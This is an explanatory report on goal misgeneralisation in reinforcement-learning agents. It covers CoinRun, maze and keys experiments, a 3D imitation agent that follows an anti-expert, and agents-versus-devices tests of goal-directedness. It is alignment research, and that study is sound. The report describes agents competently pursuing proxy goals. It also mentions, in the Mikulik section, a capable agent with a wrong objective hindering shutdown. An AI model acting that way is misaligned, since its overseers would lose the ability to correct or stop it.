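# New goals and new environments: two kinds of generalisation in trained agents

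## What can be new for a trained agent: the environment, the objective, or both

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by acting in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot arm or a building's heating system. The agent receives rewards, which are numbers that reflect how well it is doing. Over many attempts, training adjusts the agent so that it more often takes the actions that led to reward. Researchers have trained agents this way to master chess and Go, and AI companies use the same method as one stage in training language models.

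Generalisation concerns what a trained agent does in situations it did not train in. The environment may be new, as when a robot trained in simulation starts work in a real warehouse, or the objective may be new, as when someone asks the agent for something it never had to do before. Often both are new. In any of these cases, an agent can act skilfully while pursuing something its designers never wanted.

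### A corridor with a coin in it

A small example is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A corridor has nine cells, numbered 1 to 9 from left to right. The agent starts in cell 5, and a coin lies in cell 9.

The state is everything about the environment at a given moment that affects what can happen next. In the corridor, this includes the agent's position, the coin's position and the corridor's length. In each state the agent picks an action, which here is a step left, a step right or staying put. The transition function gives the probability of each next state for each state and action. In the corridor, a step always moves the agent one cell unless a wall blocks it. The reward is 1 when the agent reaches the coin, which ends the episode, and 0 at every other step. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In modern systems a neural network computes it, sometimes from the whole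 history of the episode rather than only the current state.

Training searches for a policy with a high return, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Researchers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, making the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight to the coin collects its reward on the fourth step and has a return of 0.9³, or about 0.73. An agent that first wanders one cell to the left needs six steps and has a return of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. An agent's regret is the difference between its return and that of the best possible policy for the same objective in the same environment, so the wandering agent's regret is 0.14. Even the agent that walks straight to the coin has a lot of regret if the objective was something other than the coin.

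Three possible policies are "fetch the coin", which goes to the coin wherever it is, "go right to the end", and "take four steps right", after which the agent stands still. In the training corridor, all three visit cells 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 in that order, so they earn the same reward at every step. They therefore have the same return and zero regret, and no amount of further training in this corridor would favour one over another.

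The policies behave differently under distribution shift, which is any difference between the situations met in training and those met afterwards. If the corridor grows to 13 cells and the coin moves to the new end, "fetch the coin" and "go right to the end" both reach the coin in eight steps, but "take four steps right" stops in cell 9, four cells short. If the corridor instead keeps its nine cells and the coin moves to cell 2, "fetch the coin" goes left to the coin, while "go right to the end" goes to cell 9, which is now empty.

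| Corridor | "Fetch the coin" | "Go right to the end" | "Take four steps right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 cells, coin in cell 9 (training) | gets the coin | gets the coin | gets the coin |
| 13 cells, coin in cell 13 | gets the coin | gets the coin | stops in cell 9 |
| 9 cells, coin in cell 2 | gets the coin | stops in cell 9 | stops in cell 9 |
| 13 cells, coin in cell 2 | gets the coin | stops in cell 13 | stops in cell 9 |

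"Take four steps right" fails in the longer corridor because the policy was a memorised movement, which no longer accomplishes anything in the new layout. This is a capability failure. When the coin moves, "go right to the end" fails because of goal misgeneralisation. The agent is as competent as ever and the feedback in training was correct throughout, but it pursues something unintended. The right-hand end was a proxy, an objective that agreed with the intended one in training but can differ from it elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a change that exposes this difference, like moving the coin to cell 2, a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift. The corridor is a toy example, but neural networks trained on the video game CoinRun did much the same thing in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

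Even when its task stays the same, an agent can generalise in two ways. Environment generalisation means staying competent when the layout, dynamics or observations differ from training. Goal generalisation means continuing to pursue the intended objective in situations outside training. An agent that has learned to "go right to the end" shows environment generalisation but not goal generalisation. Lengthening the corridor would not have revealed this, because the coin was still at the end.

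### Asking for a key instead

None of the three policies can accept an instruction. Designers can give a new objective only to a goal-conditioned agent, which receives its objective as an input along with its observations. For example, they could put a key in cell 3 of the old corridor, leave the coin in cell 9, and change the instruction from "coin" to "key". Task generalisation means carrying out a new objective supplied in this way.

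For the test to be fair, the instruction must have varied in training, naming the coin in some episodes and perhaps a lamp or a cup in others. If every training episode used the word "coin", the word carried no information, and an agent could ignore it without losing reward. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make the related point that when rewards differ between episodes, a policy often needs some indication of the current goal to do well in all of them.

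With an instruction in place, environment and objective can each be old or new, which gives four cases.

| Environment | Instruction | What success means |
|---|---|---|
| Old: 9 cells, coin in cell 9 | Old: "coin" | The agent walks right to cell 9, as it did in training |
| New: 13 cells, coin in cell 13 | Old: "coin" | The agent keeps walking past the old end until it reaches the coin |
| Old: 9 cells, key in cell 3 | New: "key" | The agent walks left to the key and leaves the coin alone |
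| New: 13 cells, key in cell 13, coin in cell 3 | New: "key" | The agent leaves the coin alone and walks further than it ever has, to the key |

When nothing is new, success is weak evidence of what the agent has learned, because all three of the original policies succeeded. When the corridor is longer but the instruction is the same, success shows competence in the new layout. To learn about the goal, a tester also has to move the coin away from the end. When only the instruction is new, the agent can walk as well as before but has to use that skill differently. An agent that hears "key" and walks to the coin has lost no skill, and its regret measured against the coin is zero. When both are new, the agent has to handle both changes at once, but it could also get the key by luck if it ignored the instruction and went right to the end. A careful tester would run it again with the key and the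 coin swapped.

Researchers have studied agents facing a new environment, a new objective, or both. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) was an early attempt at a common test for new environments. Its experiments varied the system dynamics but kept the goal and rewards the same. They also separated interpolation, where the test parameters resemble those from training, from extrapolation, where they do not. Agents can fail abruptly in new environments. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, cite earlier work in which policies that had mastered the Atari game Breakout broke down after the experimenters shifted the paddle by a few pixels.

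An agent can be given a new objective in an environment it was trained in. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies whether a policy trained to reach nearby goals can reach distant ones when the dynamics and observations stay the same. In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) trained policies by imitation on recordings of short trips through a maze, then tested them on journeys across the whole maze. The recordings covered every stretch of these journeys, but no single recording contained a whole journey. Ordinary imitation succeeded 31% of the time on their navigation tasks. Success rose to 79% when they trained a model to predict which places could be reached by joining pieces of different recordings, and used its predictions as extra practice goals.

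Researchers have mostly studied the two kinds of novelty separately. According to Nikulski and colleagues, methods for new rewards typically assume that the dynamics stay the same, and methods for new dynamics typically assume a fixed reward. Their method handles both by giving the agent two lists of numbers, one describing the reward and the other the dynamics. It reached a policy accuracy of 93.6% in a grid world, on combinations of reward and dynamics absent from training. Versions trained with only the rewards varying, or only the dynamics, reached 86.8% and 91.3%. These gaps are modest, the grid world is simple, and the method assumes that rewards and dynamics are both weighted sums of known features. Still, the results suggest that training on one kind of novelty does not fully replace training on the other.

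### The same words for different things

The terminology in this field is a mess, and a reader who goes from here to the papers should expect to trip over it.

Jeen (2025), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, uses a thermostat to distinguish a new objective from a new environment. An agent that learned to hold a building at 22°C and must now hold it at 18°C faces task generalisation. If the target stays at 22°C but the agent moves from a residential building to an office block, it faces what he calls dynamics generalisation, because the two buildings heat up and cool down differently. Dynamics generalisation is one part of environment generalisation as defined above, which also covers new layouts and new observations. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use the terms "task generalisation" and "domain generalisation" for roughly the same pair.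 Other authors reserve "domain generalisation" for the harder case where training and test environments come from different distributions.

"Goal generalisation" has been used in two senses. Lawson and colleagues use "zero-shot goal generalization" for reaching supplied goals that the policy did not train on, which is task generalisation. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, use "goal generalisation" for which objectives a trained agent pursues in unfamiliar environments. An agent could do well on one and badly on the other. For example, it might fetch any other object it is told to, but run to the right-hand end of the environment whenever the instruction says "coin". This report uses the term in the second sense, for whether an agent still pursues the intended objective in an unfamiliar environment.

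Richens and colleagues also define a failure rate δ, similar to regret, to measure how well an agent carries out the goals it is given. For every goal in some set, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If the corridor were so slippery that even a perfect agent fetched the key only 90% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 would have to fetch it at least 81% of the time. From a bound of this sort, they prove that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned a world model, meaning information from which one can predict the results of actions. The failure rate measures success only at the given goal, so it does not show what a failing agent was pursuing.

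### How researchers usually test generalisation

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard design, which treats an environment as a family of related problems. A context, such as a level number, friction coefficient, colour scheme or destination, picks out one member of the family and stays fixed throughout an episode. It can affect the starting state, the transition function, the observations and the reward. The experimenter trains the policy on one set of contexts and tests it on another with no further training, which is called zero-shot policy transfer. A policy with memory may still adapt within a test episode, but it gets no practice episodes beforehand.

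In Procgen, for example, a suite of arcade-style games with levels generated from random seeds, researchers train an agent for 25 million steps on 200 fixed levels of a game, then score it on the full range of levels. They often also report the generalisation gap, which is the average return in training minus the average return in testing. Kirk and colleagues warn against relying on the gap alone, since a policy that acts at random in both training and testing has a gap of about zero.

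In the same scheme, a supplied objective is a part of the context that the policy can see. In the survey's example, a self-driving car knows its destination, while the weather, the city and the road surface vary around it. Tests, however, have mostly varied the surroundings. Of the 52 test environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued for the earlier version of the survey, 39 varied the states, 27 the observations, 19 the dynamics and 19 the reward. Only one varied the dynamics alone, and none varied the reward alone. This is partly because it is easier to rearrange or recolour a simulated world than to build a simulator with adjustable physics or design a way of telling the agent about a new goal. Kirk and colleagues also criticise tests that rely entirely on random seeds, because the experimenter then cannot control which feature changes from one level to the next. Experimenters need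 that control to test whether an agent is pursuing a coin or the end of a corridor.

A second difficulty, which better-chosen levels do not remove, is that the score is a return, so it does not show why the agent fell short. If the coin is moved to cell 2, the policies "go right to the end" and "take four steps right" both score zero and have the same generalisation gap.

### Robustness as two quantities

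Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, a short note on the AI Alignment Forum, proposed describing robustness along two axes, something like "capabilities" and "alignment", instead of on a single scale from fragile to robust. The idea came out of work with Joar Skalse, Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger on "mesa-optimisers", trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective. Training selects such a system because it does well on the base objective, the one its designers reward. In situations like those in training, one can therefore expect it to act competently and produce the outcomes they want. In a new situation, it may stop acting competently, or it may competently pursue an objective that differs from the base objective.

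More robustness is always better on the single scale but not on the plane, where robust capabilities are worth having only so far as the objective is robust too. This is the note's most consequential claim. For some systems, Mikulik argued, we might prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. Suppose the corridor has a vase on the floor of cell 13 and the coin is in cell 2. An agent following "take four steps right" stops harmlessly in cell 9, while one following "go right to the end" reaches the vase every time, and more skill at getting past obstacles would only make the breakage more certain. Mikulik gave a more serious example, in which a sufficiently capable agent with the wrong objective might hinder attempts to shut it down.

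He acknowledged that neither of his two axes had a clear measure, whereas ordinary robustness can be measured by the drop in performance on the base objective between familiar and unfamiliar situations. A commenter, William_S, proposed a measure of capability. An evaluator would infer from the agent's behaviour in the new situation what reward it seems to be maximising, then train a fresh system until it does equally well on that reward. The more training steps this takes, the more capable the original agent is judged to be.

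Others in the discussion under *2-D Robustness* doubted that capability and objective can be separated, because any behaviour, however inept, perfectly pursues a reward function that rewards exactly that behaviour. An agent that takes four steps right, for example, is perfect at taking four steps right. A reply in the same thread granted that behaviour alone does not settle the matter without further assumptions, but pointed out that people usually have more evidence. For instance, they can test whether a little extra training or a different prompt restores the wanted behaviour. Some robots plan by searching through possible movements, and it would be unreasonable to say that such a robot wanted to fail when an unfamiliar setting made the search too hard for it to find a good movement.

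The reply seems right, at least for simple cases. An agent that halts in cell 9 of the longer corridor might be following a memorised movement or might be heading for cell 9 on purpose. If it starts in cell 3 instead, the memorised movement ends in cell 7, while an agent heading for cell 9 carries on to cell 9. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a formal version of this test in a grid world. For each policy, the experimenters computed how well its path fitted an agent steering towards some square, and how well it fitted a "device" that reacts without any goal. A policy that always reached the goal was classed as an agent, and so was one that reliably went to where the goal used to be. A policy that had memorised its route and moved at random elsewhere was classed as a device. This gives at least one working way to tell the two failures apart, but the calculation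 needs a list of candidate goals. In a grid world that list is easy to write down, because it is every square the agent can reach.

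## Game-playing agents that ran past the coin

The corridor's three policies are easy to tell apart because each comes with a description, but a trained neural network has none, so researchers have to infer its goal from its behaviour. Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which reports the first experiments to show goal misgeneralisation in agents whose policies are large neural networks.

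The experiments used four tasks built from Procgen games. In each task, a proxy matched the intended goal perfectly or almost perfectly in training but diverged from it in the test. The networks typically trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. They received only the pixels on the screen and had no memory of earlier frames.

### The coin at the end of every level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents handle levels they have not seen. A character starts at the far left of a level and the coin is at the far right, with many stationary and moving obstacles between them. Touching an obstacle kills the character, the level times out after 1,000 steps, and only the coin gives a reward.

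Langosco and colleagues put the coin at the right-hand end of every training level, then moved it to a random reachable spot for the test. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Counting the coins it collected would not have shown this clearly, because a coin in a random spot often lies on the way to the end. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple script that chose at random between three ways of moving right collected it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues thought the trained agent's small advantage probably came from its skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. When they watched it play one level, it jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the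 coin in plain view behind it.

Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. An agent that ignores coins should run into them equally often whether or not it can see them. Their agent missed the visible coin a little less often than this baseline predicts, so it may have been somewhat drawn to the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with another training algorithm and a network that had memory. Averaged over ten training runs, their agents earned almost the same reward with the coin visible as with it invisible, so any attraction to the coin was weak.

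For comparison, the slides for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* include a capability failure in the same game, which the experimenters produced by changing the contrast of the agent's image. In their main experiment, they counted a level as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end, and as goal misgeneralisation if it missed the coin and reached the end.

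The experimenters trained further agents with the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels (2,000 of 100,000) greatly reduced how often the agents ran past the coin, and larger shares helped more. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins in the rest of the level too.

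The original 100,000 levels varied only in their layouts and obstacles. This taught the agent to navigate but not to seek the coin, because running to the end always collected it. A few levels where running to the end missed the coin were more useful for teaching the agent to seek it than a great many ordinary levels, and later researchers have looked for ways to find such levels automatically.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the agent's goal without using any rewards from the new levels. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, compared the training levels with unlabelled images from levels where the coin had moved, and constructed two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could then choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the coin reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels,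 well above 59.13%, but it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of them.

### A wall the agent could walk through

Both "move right" and "go to the wall at the end" describe what the CoinRun agent did. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to tell the two apart.

The test also compared the actor and the critic, the two parts of an agent trained with PPO. The actor chooses the actions, and the critic predicts from the same image how much reward is still to come. In this system, the two shared visual layers but were otherwise separate networks. During training, the critic's predictions help determine whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, and PPO adjusts the actor accordingly. After training, the actor plays without the critic.

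The experimenters first tested the critic alone on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. Its predictions were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference.

They then let the agent play with the permeable wall. It reached the wall in 114 episodes and went straight through every time. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had stood in training. An actor pursuing what the critic valued would have stopped there or turned back after passing through. Langosco and colleagues concluded that the actor had learned to move right and the critic to value the wall, and they called the actor's objective a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

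The experiment is neat, but "objective" overstates what the critic learned. A critic makes predictions, and in training this one was right to predict a reward next to the wall. Neither network had any experience of the far side, since the wall was solid and the coin ended the episode. The experiment does show a practical problem with inspecting the critic to find out what the agent is after. Someone who did so would have concluded that the agent was after the wall, but the agent walked through it.

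### Cheese in the corner, and a yellow gem

The first maze task resembles CoinRun. A mouse has to find a piece of cheese, which was always in the top right corner during training but could be anywhere in the test. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

In a further experiment, the cheese could appear anywhere within a square region in that corner, and the experimenters made the region larger for each new agent. The corner was therefore only a rough guide to where the cheese was. The agents found the cheese more often as the region grew, but Langosco and colleagues were somewhat surprised that they kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

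Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later examined one of these agents much more closely in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The agent had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5×5 squares, and they ran it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner forked. It went to the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances partly predicted whether it would: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, and the straight-line and path distances from the fork to the cheese. A statistical model that used only these distances was right 82.4% of the time. Even after allowing for path length, the agent was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was closer to the fork in a straight line.

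So this agent had something like two goals, not just reaching the corner, and the layout of the maze affected which one prevailed.

Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network and found, about halfway through it, 11 channels out of 128 whose activity tracked the position of the cheese. They could often send the mouse to a different part of the maze by raising a single value in one of these channels, out of 32,768 values at that stage. The network registered the cheese even in some mazes where the mouse went to the corner, so the agent's failure was not simply an inability to recognise cheese in an unusual place.

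The same doubt is harder to dismiss in the second maze task, where the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so that no location could serve as a proxy. When tested in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). Whether this is goal misgeneralisation or success depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things.

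Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) reran this experiment in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* and found that the red line was often missing from the images the agent received. The game shrinks each image to 64×64 pixels, which erased lines about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time. The 89% may therefore partly reflect cases where the agent could not see the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the task as a 5×5 maze in which both objects were always visible, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

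The original finding therefore holds up, but its explanation changed. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek swapped the red line for a green one, many of the agents chose the line, while others still chose the yellow gem. An agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green. It can learn to find a yellow line by looking in the red grid, the green grid or both, and nothing in training favours one of these over another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek hypothesised that agents that relied on green chose the green line and agents that relied on red chose the gem. To test this, they trained new agents on a plain black background and measured how strongly each preferred green lines to red ones. That measure predicted a good part of the agents' preferences between the yellow gem and the red line (R² = 0.56), though it left some odd cases unexplained.

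The apparent preference for colour over shape was therefore largely an arbitrary choice of colour channel, and it varied between agents trained with the same procedure. A developer who tests one agent and finds that it generalises as intended has weaker evidence about how other agents from that procedure will generalise.

### Keys and chests

In the last of the four tasks, the mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening a chest gives a reward. Matthew Barnett suggested the game, and Langosco and colleagues adapted it from Procgen's Heist. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels reversed that ratio.

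Suppose a training level has three keys and six chests. Every key will open a chest, so an agent that grabs each key it can find and opens chests along the way does very well. Now suppose a test level has six keys and three chests. The agent needs only three keys, and looking for the others wastes time. The trained agent still routinely gathered all the keys before opening the last chests. Sometimes it even tried to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode on this with a chest still unopened.

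The agent had come to pursue keys for their own sake, although they are a means to opening chests. Reaching the right-hand end had always coincided with reaching the coin in training, but collecting keys was never a perfect proxy for the intended goal, since a key earns no reward until the agent finds a chest. Training penalised detours only slightly. The discount factor was 0.999, so opening a chest 100 steps later reduced its discounted reward by about 10%.

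This makes the keys task the most lifelike of the four and also the vaguest. The agent did open some chests, so "collect keys" is not quite its objective, and Langosco and colleagues described it as "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests". *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* rebuilt the task and also found the proxy hard to define, so it reported the average number of keys in the mouse's inventory instead. Its test levels had at most three reachable chests, so a mouse with more than three keys had probably collected more than it could use.

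### When to expect a proxy

Langosco and colleagues proposed two preconditions for goal misgeneralisation. First, training must be varied enough for the agent to acquire robust skills, because otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of actions that fail in a new level. Second, there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but correlates much less, or negatively, in the new situation. The second condition follows from the agent's success in training, since whatever it was pursuing there must have correlated with reward.

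They describe both conditions as necessary. The second is necessary almost by definition. The first looks more like a strong tendency, since an agent could in principle learn "go right to the end" from a single corridor. That tendency is uncomfortable because the varied training that protects an agent against capability failure also enables it to pursue the wrong thing competently.

Langosco and colleagues point out that these conditions are easily met, because almost any realistic task needs varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. Whether an agent adopts a proxy depends on what is easy to learn with its network and training algorithm. They expect agents to favour proxies that rest on simpler features than the intended goal, or that are achieved more often along the way, as collecting keys is compared with opening chests. They compare this to evolution, which selected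 humans for reproductive success but produced people who care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

This account explains the four results better than it would have predicted them. Nobody could have predicted from looking at the yellow line which colour channel a given agent would use.

### Agent or device?

In all four tasks, a person watched the agent and judged that it was pursuing something. The grid-world test instead uses a calculation to sort policies into agents and devices. Langosco and colleagues took the method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people explain some systems by their mechanism and others by their goals, depending on which explanation works better. We don't need to suppose that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but supposing that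 a chess program is trying to win helps us predict much of what it does.

To turn this into a calculation, take a trajectory τ, the record of where a system went and what it did. Then compute how probable τ is under each kind of explanation:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over all candidate reward functions R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over all candidate devices d

Here η is the prior, each candidate's weight before any evidence. If agents and devices start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent as p_agent / (p_agent + p_device). On this definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if it earns a low reward in the test and its trajectories are on average more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

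The experimenters used a 20×20 grid with walls. They added the true goal of each episode to the list of reachable squares and gave every candidate equal weight. For each goal, they assumed the agent takes a best step towards it with probability 1 − ε and some other step with probability ε, then averaged over all values of ε from 0 to 1. This lets clumsy agents count as agents, but gives their paths a much lower probability. Suppose one of the four possible moves is best at each step. If all ten steps of a path are best steps towards some square, the probability of the path given that goal is the average of (1 − ε)¹⁰, which is 1/11. If only five of the ten are, the probability is about 1 in 670,000.

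A device is a table of reactions to the kind of cell ahead, such as an empty cell or a wall, given the direction of the last move. "Turn right at a wall" is a device. Devices describe repetitive motion well, but they are bad at describing a path that turns in open space to head towards a destination, because the cell ahead looks the same whether or not the system is about to turn.

Langosco and colleagues then scored four kinds of trajectory. The numbers are negative logarithms of probabilities, so lower means a better explanation.

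| Trajectory | Score as agent | Score as device | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution: shortest path to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralisation: shortest path to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure: random steps, unless it happens upon the memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust: shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

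In the first row, 5.7 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 300 and 20.8 to about 1 in a billion, so the agent explanation fits the behaviour much better. It is just as clearly better in the second row, where the system never looks for the real goal but heads so directly for the old one that a table of reactions can't predict its behaviour as well.

Rewards distinguish the misgeneralising policy from the robust one, but the last column does not. Applying Bayes' rule again within the agent explanation gives a probability for each goal that a misgeneralising agent might be pursuing.

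The figure of 0.0674 overstates how clearly the capability failure is a device. It scored 72 as an agent and 69 as a device, where lower is better, so both explanations are very poor fits and the device explanation is only slightly better. Orseau and colleagues had found the same pattern in a system that moved at random for 100 steps, which scored 144.11 as an agent and 141.64 as a device. By contrast, a system that really did react mechanically, by running in circles, scored 37.48 as an agent and 18.01 as a device.

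The experimenters generated the trajectories in the table from rules that imitate each kind of behaviour, not from trained networks, so the table shows that the calculation sorts clear cases correctly. They did not run it on the CoinRun agent, and it is not obvious which explanation it would have favoured. "Run right, and jump if something is in the way" sounds like a device. In *Agents and Devices*, a system that followed the walls of its grid at first seemed to want to avoid them, but the calculation favoured the device explanation, which scored 20.09 against 45.55 for the agent explanation (lower is better). Describing the CoinRun agent as a device may take a much longer list of reactions, because it handles moving enemies skilfully, and that would favour the agent explanation. Without that test, the most famous example of goal misgeneralisation rests on people's judgement that the agent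 was trying to get somewhere.

### What the test needs

Langosco and colleagues concede that their definition has limited practical use. It needs a prior over goals, and a useful one is hard to define outside a grid environment. The calculation also becomes intractable in large and complex environments. Ideally, one would train an agent with each candidate goal to see how it behaves, but that would require a separate training run for every goal. They add that the definition does not work well for systems made up of several agents. Shah and colleagues proposed an alternative definition that does not use reward functions and applies to any learning system.

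Later work measured how goal-directed a system is, instead of classing it as either an agent or a device. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from a candidate goal and consider, for each level of success at it, the most random policy that reaches that level. They pick the policy that best predicts what the system did, and measure how much better it predicts than chance. A mouse that has to turn left or right, and turns towards the cheese 80% of the time, scores 0.19. One that always turns towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum when there are two options. A mouse that always turns away also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is, so this measure also has to be read alongside the reward. Researchers who don't know the right goal can use the measure to search a class of goals, but they still have to choose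 the class.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think that no refinement will remove this dependence. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger, and an observer has to decide how finely to divide the possibilities before measuring anything. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. The yellow gem shows that the difficulty is real, since "yellow things" was a reasonable description of what the agent pursued until someone thought to offer it a green line. But the right reply was another experiment, and it worked. Although the observer chooses the candidates, the agent's behaviour can count against one of them once "yellow things" and "things that are bright in the green channel" are both on the list.

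## One agent that failed in both ways

A loss of skill and a wrong goal are easiest to compare in a single agent. Shah and colleagues had such an agent from an earlier Google DeepMind project on imitation. It could fail either way, depending on what they changed after training.

*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that moves around a simulated 3D world with bumpy ground, obstacles and several coloured spheres. It has to visit the spheres repeatedly in a particular order, but the order changes from episode to episode and the agent isn't given it. The agent gains 1 point for the first sphere it enters and for each correct sphere after that, and loses 1 point for each incorrect one. Going through the order backwards also counts, so with five spheres, 2 of the 24 possible cycles are right and a random guess has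 a 1 in 12 chance of being correct.

In training, the agent shared the world with a bot scripted to visit the spheres in the correct order, which appeared and disappeared during the task. The agent got no reward for following the bot, but doing so led it to the right spheres, so it learned to follow the bot and to repeat its route after it disappeared.

### An upside-down view and a bad guide

When Shah and colleagues flipped the agent's observations vertically, it got stuck in one place, which is a capability failure. In a separate test, they left the observations unchanged and replaced the expert bot with an "anti-expert", which visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert as skilfully as it had followed the expert, and kept collecting penalties.

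Shah and colleagues report that when the agent is with the expert, it scores about as well as the expert does. Standing still or moving at random scores 0 or 1, but with the anti-expert the agent scores far below zero.

The scoring rules explain why. Suppose the right order is A, B, C, D, E. An anti-expert that repeats A, C, E, B, D is wrong at every step after the first. An agent that follows it for ten visits scores 1 − 9 = −8, while one that follows an expert for ten visits scores 10. A stuck agent never reaches a wrong sphere, so it loses no points. Finding a sphere, getting past the obstacles and keeping up with the bot all take skill, but here that skill takes the agent to more wrong spheres. A faster agent that made 20 visits would score −18.

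This result is a measured example of Mikulik's claim about robust capabilities. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) applies the same reasoning to agents that plan with two learned models, one that predicts results and one that judges them. If the judging model is biased, improving the predictive model can make goal failures worse. The ranking may not hold in other settings, though, because getting stuck carries no penalty in this game but could be dangerous for a car on a motorway.

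The agent receives its own rewards as part of its input, so it could observe the penalties. An agent pursuing the right order would have abandoned the bot after a penalty or two.

"Copy the demonstration" seems to fit the agent's behaviour better than "follow the red agent", where the red agent is the bot. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) give the second description in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*. It can't be quite right, because Bhoopchand and colleagues found that when a bot demonstrated a wrong route and then vanished, the agent kept repeating that route alone. It is still unclear whether the agent remembers a path through space or an order of spheres. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest testing this by moving the spheres when the bot disappears while keeping their order the same.

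### Could it have done what was wanted?

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation in terms of what a model is capable of and what its behaviour achieves. A model is capable of a task in some setting if someone can tune it to do the task well there quickly, compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording a prompt or training on a little extra data. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already achieves that goal without tuning, whether or not anything inside the network represents the goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the model is capable of achieving the intended goal in a new setting, but its behaviour there achieves some other goal instead.

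An experiment with Gopher, a DeepMind language model, fits the definition. The prompt gave ten examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with two unknowns whose values the model had to ask for. Gopher then coped with expressions that had one or three unknowns. When there were none, it still asked a pointless question, such as "What's 6?", before answering. It had the skill to evaluate the expressions, but its behaviour was consistent with "ask something, then answer".

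The tuning idea comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex. Codex wrote buggier code when shown examples with subtle bugs than when shown correct examples, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Its code after the correct examples showed that it was capable of better. The Codex researchers added the condition that the model must also be able to distinguish situations where the user wants one output from those where the user wants another, which Shah and colleagues leave out.

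The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which rests on the agents-and-devices test, requires only goal-directed behaviour and low reward, even if the agent could not have done better. If the coin in CoinRun were invisible, the agent would run purposefully to the end of the level and miss it, so its goal would have misgeneralised by this definition. Shah and colleagues' definition would not count this as goal misgeneralisation, because no quick tuning would enable an agent to seek out a coin it cannot see. Their definition handles this case better, since a perfect coin-seeker would miss the coin too.

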